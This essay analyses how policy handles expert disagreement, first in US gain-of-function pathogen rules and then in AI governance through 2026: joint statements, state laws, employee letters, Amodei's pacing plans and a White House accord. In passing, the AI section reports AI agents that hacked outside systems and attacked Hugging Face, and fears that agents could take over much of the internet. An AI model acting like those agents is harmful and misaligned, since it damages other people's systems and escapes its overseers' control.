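According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Gryphon put the yearly probability that an accident in this kind of research in the United States would cause a global pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%. This range covers the whole country, so it is lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate for the same number of laboratories. It is much further from Fouchier's estimate, since it would take about 660,000 laboratories as safe as he claimed his was to produce even Gryphon's lowest figure.

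The study therefore gave officials good reason to reject the claim that the risk was practically zero. It still left a fiftyfold range, wide enough for reasonable people to disagree about particular experiments. Gryphon also judged deliberate misuse to be about as serious a risk as accidents. Accident records don't cover misuse, and its risk is much harder to estimate because it depends on what malicious people might do.

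Better data would narrow the range of risk estimates. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk*, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), two members of the firm, called for basic research into how laboratory accidents happen. But accident data could not show how many lives the experiments might save, or how much risk the public should accept for knowledge whose uses nobody can predict. Officials had to make those judgements or choose someone to make them.

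### From a voluntary pause to a funding ban

None of the policies averaged the estimates.

| Date | Policy | How it dealt with the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| January 2012 | Flu researchers pause their own work | Hedge |
| October 2014 | Government pauses new funding | Hedge |
| December 2017 | Health department reviews projects case by case | Review body |
| May 2024 | More projects need review | Implicit bargain, with review |
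| May 2025 | President orders funding suspended | One side's view prevails |
| July 2026 | Funding ban, with review of borderline projects | One side's view prevails, with a review body |

In January 2012, 39 researchers defended their work as safe and important but agreed to stop it for 60 days. They extended the pause and ended it after a year, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. Three leading flu researchers had already said that the conditions for resuming were met in some countries. Critics had time to make their case during the pause but had no say in when it ended.

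In October 2014, the government itself paused new funding for experiments that could make influenza and the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more dangerous. In Scientific American, Lipsitch welcomed the pause as a chance to have a debate that had stalled years earlier. The pause was a hedge that delayed some research but avoided a possible disaster if the experiments were unsafe.

Officials tied the end of the pause to a system for reviewing projects, not to any finding about the risk. Their biosecurity advisory board recommended resuming funding once the health department had such a system, and the department resumed it in December 2017, as *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* describes. The system applied to experiments that would enhance a pathogen "likely" to spread uncontrollably among people and "likely" to cause serious illness or death. It excluded pathogens found in nature, however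 dangerous.

COVID-19 revived the argument but didn't settle it. In *Rethinking Gain-of-Function Experiments in the Context of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2020) thought that the pandemic supported some arguments on both sides and cast doubt on others. People still disagree about whether the virus came from a laboratory or from animals, so each side could interpret the pandemic in a way that fit its existing beliefs.

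The Biden administration's policy of May 2024 came closest to a bargain. It required special review for more studies than before, but was narrower than a proposal from the previous year, according to University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Lipsitch gave it an A minus when he spoke to Zimmer and Mueller (2024). Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins who has since criticised tighter rules as a threat to science, also praised parts of it, though she thought its success would depend on how officials interpreted it.

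This policy had hardly begun when President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025. According to the University of Maine, NIH then ended support for what the order called "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern or without adequate oversight, and suspended the rest at least until a new policy was in place. By September the deadline for the replacement had passed, and Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that the delay was "very disappointing".

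### The 2026 policy

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or has "a substantial risk" of achieving any of seven outcomes. These outcomes include making a pathogen spread more easily and recreating an extinct one. Researchers and their institutions must assess the risks and benefits of any project that might meet this definition. A single national review body then advises the funding agency on whether the project falls under the ban, within 90 days if possible.

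Scientists also have to declare in writing whether their work could fall under the policy. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative declarations each year, and violators can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. If an audit always exposed a false declaration, the expected ban for making one would be at most 15 months. That is a strong deterrent for a laboratory that depends on grants, but the policy does not directly ban privately funded research. It also exempts purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, unless a foreign entity of concern takes part. The White House is to convene a group to monitor how AI affects this area.

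NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) states that paused projects will stay paused until the agencies issue guidance and set up the review body. The body was due by mid-October and the guidance by mid-November, although another part of the policy gives agencies until January. Neither seems to have been announced by early December. The pause affects 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

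### Agreeing on who decides

The 2017 and 2024 policies were procedural compromises. They specified who would decide and what questions the decision-maker had to answer. People could accept these rules without agreeing on the risk.

Fouchier and Lipsitch disagreed enormously about how likely an altered virus was to escape from a laboratory, but much less about whether the experiments were meant to create a virus that spreads more easily. A rule that requires review of such experiments therefore doesn't require them to agree on the chance of an accident. Reviewing projects one at a time also helps with their disagreement about safety measures, because reviewers can inspect a particular laboratory and judge how much its precautions reduce the risk, instead of choosing between a national average and the laboratory's own claims.

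Reviewers still have to estimate the disputed probability when they judge whether a project's benefits justify its risks. A reviewer who shares Fouchier's estimate will approve almost any useful project, while one who shares Lipsitch and Inglesby's will approve very few. Choosing the reviewers can therefore matter as much as choosing the weights in a linear or geometric pool. Parties who accept the review procedure without agreeing on who the reviewers will be may only have postponed their dispute.

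This is why the critics' complaints about secrecy matter. They thought too few projects reached the 2017 review and that outsiders could not tell how reviewers judged them. In *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020) wanted officials to publish each review before the experiment began and a senior official to sign off on each approval. Lipsitch's main objection to the 2024 policy was that the public would still learn little about the projects under review.

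Defenders of a narrow review can answer that it keeps ordinary infectious disease research from waiting months for permission. Defenders of secrecy can argue that publishing detailed reviews might help someone misuse the research. That risk justifies withholding technical details, but not the number of projects, the reviewers' names or their general reasons. The 2026 policy requires some disclosure. The review body must name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and publish a yearly report on its recommendations. However, the agencies that fund the research will set up this body, which the policy calls independent, and its members will include government officials.

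Researchers on the other side object that the rules are too vague and hold up useful work. The American Society for Microbiology's *ASM Statement on USG High-Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026) supports strong oversight but warns that the new policy's broad categories could weaken the country's response to outbreaks. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the society's chief strategy officer said the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research. Gronvall thought the policy was meant to discourage infectious disease research in general.

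The government answers that the policy does not prohibit the development of essential medical products. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that the policy also replaces a system based on lists of pathogens with one based on the likely consequences of research. That is an advantage, because a list can't include a pathogen that nobody has made yet. But the paused tuberculosis projects support the objection. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is unlikely to cause the kind of pandemic that started the dispute.

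The policy also leaves open the hardest decision, which is whether to ban a project or only review it. It bans projects with "a substantial risk" of a listed outcome and sends those with a "non-trivial likelihood" of one to review, but it gives no number for either phrase. Two reviewers could agree that an experiment has a 5% chance of making a bacterium more transmissible and still disagree about whether to ban it. Under the policy, some research should not happen "in any circumstance", yet according to a footnote to the definition, the potential benefits for medicine should be weighed against the harm. Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter rules, expects the result to be anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

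A separate NIH proposal addresses the accident rate. In August 2026, NIH (2026) invited comments on a general biosafety policy that would cover all biohazards and reduce paperwork for low-risk research. Both sides have reason to support safer laboratories, and good accident reports from those laboratories would gradually replace the four infections that much of the argument has relied on as evidence.

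Procedures also favour one side when nobody makes a decision. Under the 2017 system, an experiment could go ahead if nobody referred it for review, which favoured the researchers. Since 2025 a flagged project has had to wait, so every missed deadline favours the researchers' critics, even when most of them would approve the project. Parties negotiating a review body should therefore agree on what happens to a project while the body is deciding, and what happens if the government never sets the body up.

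## What opposed camps in AI policy have agreed on

In November 2025, the magazine Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement in which two groups of analysts who expect very different things from AI listed policies they all support. One group had written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly become far more capable than people. The other was Narayanan and Kapoor, who compare AI to electricity in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* and expect it to change society gradually.

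The statement came out of a workshop that members of both groups attended in July 2025 at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. They spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, then drafted the statement from his conversations with both groups, and the others rewrote it until it matched their views. The next few years were an easier subject than extinction by 2100, which the forecasters in the 2023 debate discussed for eight weeks.

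The authors all accept that:

- companies that develop the most advanced AI should have to disclose their safety measures and explain why they think their systems are safe
- independent auditors should evaluate those systems during and after training
- whistleblowers and outside safety researchers need stronger legal protection
- governments should build enough technical expertise to follow what the industry is doing
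- current AI systems should not control critical systems, such as nuclear weapons or data centres, on their own
- rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it.

They also agree that nobody has solved alignment and that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good.

The list includes no limit on training, no government power to block a release, no treaty and no probability of catastrophe. Its authors want governments to watch for a secret "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster, but did not agree on what a government should do if it found one.

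### The shared forecasts a year later

The two groups also made forecasts together, and some already look too cautious. In one, they thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system would match or beat experts on all the main benchmarks of the time, perhaps including the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on that test, according to results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. That run used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. With the standard setup the model scored 70.3%, so the forecast has not quite come true.

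They were clearly wrong about research. They expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to "independently discover new science", but in October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model mostly worked from a single prompt per problem. They also expected that AI would be unable to work alone for long periods until it could do virtually everything people can. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, from METR, reports that by November 2026 public models could succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours.

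Their forecasts about the wider economy have held up better. They expected people to still be doing most jobs in early 2029, and only a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to census figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Each camp can find support in the past year, because AI's abilities have grown at a pace closer to what *AI 2027* predicted, while businesses have adopted it gradually, as Narayanan and Kapoor expected.

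Most of the listed policies did not depend on the forecasts. Audits, whistleblower protection and government expertise are more useful if AI improves faster than expected. The exception is support for spreading AI through the economy, which seemed safer under the earlier forecast that AI would remain mostly a tool. Faster progress also makes the listed policies less likely to be enough. Disclosure helps only if somebody has time to act on it, and a government that needs a year to respond may be several generations of models behind.

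### Agreement without shared reasons

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this kind of compromise an *incompletely theorized agreement*, in which people agree on a decision without settling the deeper reasons for it. In one of his examples, three supporters can all vote for a law protecting endangered species, though one believes that people have duties to nature, another wants stable ecosystems, and a third hopes that some obscure plant will yield a medicine.

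Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI policy in 2021. They were concerned about the split between people working on AI's present harms, such as discrimination, and people working on its long-term dangers. They argued that the two groups could support many of the same policies without first agreeing on which problem mattered more.

Such an agreement can pass the no-betting test, but the parties' unstated reasons matter again once someone has to apply the rule. An auditor who worries about loss of control will run different tests from one who worries about fraud. The two sides that wrote the joint statement already differ in this way over alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor think methods of controlling AI other than alignment will help manage its effects, while *AI 2027* predicts that those methods will fail as AI becomes superhuman. The two sides could disagree about how to divide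 a research budget that they all wanted to increase.

The main problem with the policies both camps accept is that they may do far too little if the concerned party is right. Suppose a package of audits and disclosure rules costs 1 unit, brings 1.5 units of ordinary benefits by exposing faults and fraud, and removes a twentieth of the risk of catastrophe. The sceptical party in the running example gains 0.56 units and the concerned party gains 10.5, so both should accept it. But the package only cuts the concerned party's expected loss from catastrophe from 200 units to 190, whereas the full precaution would cut it to 100.

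Signing could even leave the concerned party worse off if legislators then treat the problem as solved. Suppose the party had a 50% chance of winning the full precaution later. If the weaker package cut that chance to less than about 41%, holding out would have been better. But audits might uncover evidence that makes the full precaution more likely, which is a good reason to ask for audits first.

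### Narayanan and Kapoor on the middle ground

Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that there was a sensible position halfway between the two camps. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which they wrote while the joint statement was being prepared, they argue that each view is a coherent account of how technology affects society, and that combining parts of both risks inconsistency. If their own view is wrong, they expect it to be wrong as a whole, not just slightly.

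This is a good argument against blending two scenarios into one, but it doesn't rule out pooling probabilities. A government can give *AI 2027* a 10% chance and the rival account 90% without expecting a mixture of the two. Narayanan and Kapoor's practical conclusion is also less pessimistic than it sounds, since they think common ground on policy matters more than common beliefs. But they expect even the easy measures to be very hard to put into practice, and if the two sides can't achieve those, they see little hope for the radical measures that people worried about superintelligence want.

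They also found it hard to debate their differences. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, treated *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as a central question. Narayanan and Kapoor had barely mentioned it, because they thought obstacles in the outside world would limit AI however good it became at redesigning itself.

The two camps may now be closer to a shared test. In a July 2026 talk to a machine learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that the normal technology framework was correct unless there was a discontinuity, for example from recursive self-improvement. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research organisation that will study, among other things, how likely such self-improvement is. If both camps accepted the same measurement of self-improvement,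 legislators could use it in a trigger rule. But Kapoor and his co-authors still want *resilience*, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, to become the central defence, while the other camp's first priority is to slow AI development.

### Three state laws

State legislators had already reached a compromise much like the joint statement. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down, undergo yearly audits and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Newsom objected that the bill singled out models for their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings.

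A year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, and it bars them from punishing whistleblowers. It leaves out the earlier bill's ban on unreasonably risky releases, which would have required a company or a court to decide how probable a catastrophe was and what probability was too high. Checking whether a company has published a plan requires neither judgment.

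New York's RAISE Act took a similar course. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of unreasonably risky models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amend it, and the amended law relies mainly on published safety plans and on incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois has since enacted a third law on frontier AI safety. The federal bill's sponsors wanted to replace the three laws with one national standard.

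The sponsors of the state laws do not think their laws are enough. In *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down* (September 2026), Gounardes, Bores and colleagues wrote that a coordinated slowdown in AI development is probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. They asked the leading companies to start negotiating a joint framework for it immediately, with outside verification, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. The people who had won the strongest laws then available were in effect confirming the main weakness of the kind of agreement behind those laws.

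### The employees' letter of July 2026

A few weeks earlier, employees of AI companies had asked the US government, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. They argued that competition made it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. According to Fortune (2026), more than 1,200 people signed within about a day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

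The signatories asked for the ability to slow AI down, without asking for a slowdown itself. ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) instead described the letter as urging the government to slow AI's pace. The distinction probably explains why so many people could sign. Tools that impose little burden, like the institutions behind a trigger rule, can win support even from people who doubt that the world will ever need them.

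The signatories gave very different reasons in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Laura Weidinger of Google began with the possibility that AI "will be as transformational as electricity", a comparison Narayanan and Kapoor also make, and concluded that society should introduce it deliberately.

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, opposed it the same day, although Meta's chief scientist had signed it. Zuckerberg argued that talk of AI doom and centralised control was itself more dangerous, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026).

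### Amodei's two plans

In September, Amodei went further and called for a slowdown, proposing three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). First, every leading AI company would give outside evaluators ongoing access to its offices, models and training processes, much like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, since the others depend on competitors, the US government and China.

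Sam Altman of the rival company OpenAI called the evaluators a "great idea" and said his company would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. He also said companies did not have to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Elon Musk and other industry leaders also agreed that development needs to slow down. These statements did not commit anyone to a particular speed, and the same story lists competition, profit and President Trump's opposition among the obstacles.

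Two weeks later Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire outside auditors and have an independent board committee oversee it all. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. Zuckerberg, Amodei and Musk all signed. As with the joint statement, people who had opposed one another, in this case over the July letter, could evidently still agree on audits.

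They disagreed about what the accord was for. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A party that wants more will see a weak agreement as a first step, but one that wants less can cite it as a reason to stop there.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that would make much of this mandatory. Companies would have to assess the risks of new models, submit to outside testing and admit embedded evaluators, and the government could block dangerous training or releases. Nobody could use a much more capable model to improve later ones until a waiting period had passed, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days. He still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly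 because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

Anthropic's CEO also announced two voluntary steps. The company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for such research, and it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reported the delay in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

### Too weak, too self-serving or too much regulation

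The *AI 2027* team thinks the plan is too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports the risk assessments, testing and evaluators, most of which resemble items in the joint statement. But the team thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the United States could not slow down that long alone without losing its lead over China. It would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement.

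Lifland's group also modelled how much time each measure would gain, assuming that the waiting periods start soon and apply to every new model. The estimates are medians from very wide ranges.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days, required by law | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

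The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. One day's price is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that investors expected the measures to be expensive.

Other critics accept much of what is proposed but distrust the people proposing it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei is sincere but thinks each of his September proposals benefits Anthropic. He argues that bank supervision works because the government requires it and can impose large fines, whereas evaluators whom a company invites in may end up depending on its money or applying for its much better-paid jobs. He compares these evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to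 stop the fraud at its client Enron. His argument gained some support on the day of the accord, when, as Basu notes, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

The companies' interest in legal protection drew similar suspicion. Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust exemption so that competitors could discuss safety. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the industry's request a ruse. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, thought the calls for a slower pace might be sincere but would also serve the leading companies' strategic interests.

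Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry was shaping regulation for its own advantage. Karpf makes nearly the same accusation, but wants stronger government enforcement, whereas Sacks wants less regulation. Neither objection depends on how likely catastrophe is, so better evidence about the risk would not answer them, though rules that a public body writes and enforces might satisfy Karpf.

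A selfish motive doesn't make a policy bad. Some support for slowing frontier AI development comes from people who want AI to advance quickly. Venkatesh Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, sums up the argument as "slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". These supporters may leave the coalition once a slower pace is no longer the quickest route to powerful AI, which is when the concerned party would most need them.

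### What binds anyone so far

Very little of the agreement reached by December 2026 is legally binding, and the binding part does not limit the pace of development.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Published safety plans and incident reports | enacted in California and New York |
| Internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight | voluntary promise by six companies |
| Embedded evaluators | started at Anthropic; OpenAI has promised to follow |
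| 14-day wait before a new model helps with AI research | Anthropic's own experiment |
| Required wait of 60 to 90 days, and power to block models | proposal that needs an act of Congress |
| Common limits on the pace of progress | depends on competitors and the government |
| International limits | depends on China and other governments |

Measures further down the table would do more about a catastrophe and depend more on other people. Amodei's choice of commitments reflects this. If its competitors refuse to do the same, a company that admits evaluators loses little, but one that stops for a year may lose its lead. Anthropic can also revise its promises on its own, as it did with its if-then commitment.

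### Whether arguments or incidents changed minds

The joint statement sets out points on which the camps found they already agreed. Almost no one changed their mind, and the camps kept their views about the long run. The state laws likewise moved forward when their sponsors asked for less. Neither the statement nor the laws required anyone to revise their estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

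Earlier in 2026, Amodei considered even a substantial slowdown untenable because he expected authoritarian countries to carry on. By June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he was calling for regulation to catch up with the technology. He proposed mandatory outside testing and a government power to block unsafe releases, according to *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026). He already supported these measures when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and he came to support slowing down after the attack.

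He says he changed his position because AI had been speeding up AI research drastically since the summer, and because he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one in the Hugging Face attack could take over much of the internet. He had rejected earlier calls for a pause because in 2023 he saw no good use for the extra time. Models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about misbehaviour, whereas he says current models provide plenty to study.

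The attack also seems to have helped the July letter win support, since the letter appeared about a week after the attack became public. But Huxiu reports that two weeks before the letter, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already proposed an American-led body with the power to slow the industry, so the attack can't explain all the support. Commercial motives may explain some of it too, though OpenAI's decision to postpone its stock market listing while it worked on safety suggests at least one company was willing to make a real sacrifice.

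The same incidents changed sceptics' views much less. Trump and Zuckerberg signed the accord after a summer of alarming disclosures, but it left the companies to police themselves. Someone who saw the incidents as failures of testing would consider outside audits a sufficient response, and both camps had supported those audits before any of the incidents happened.
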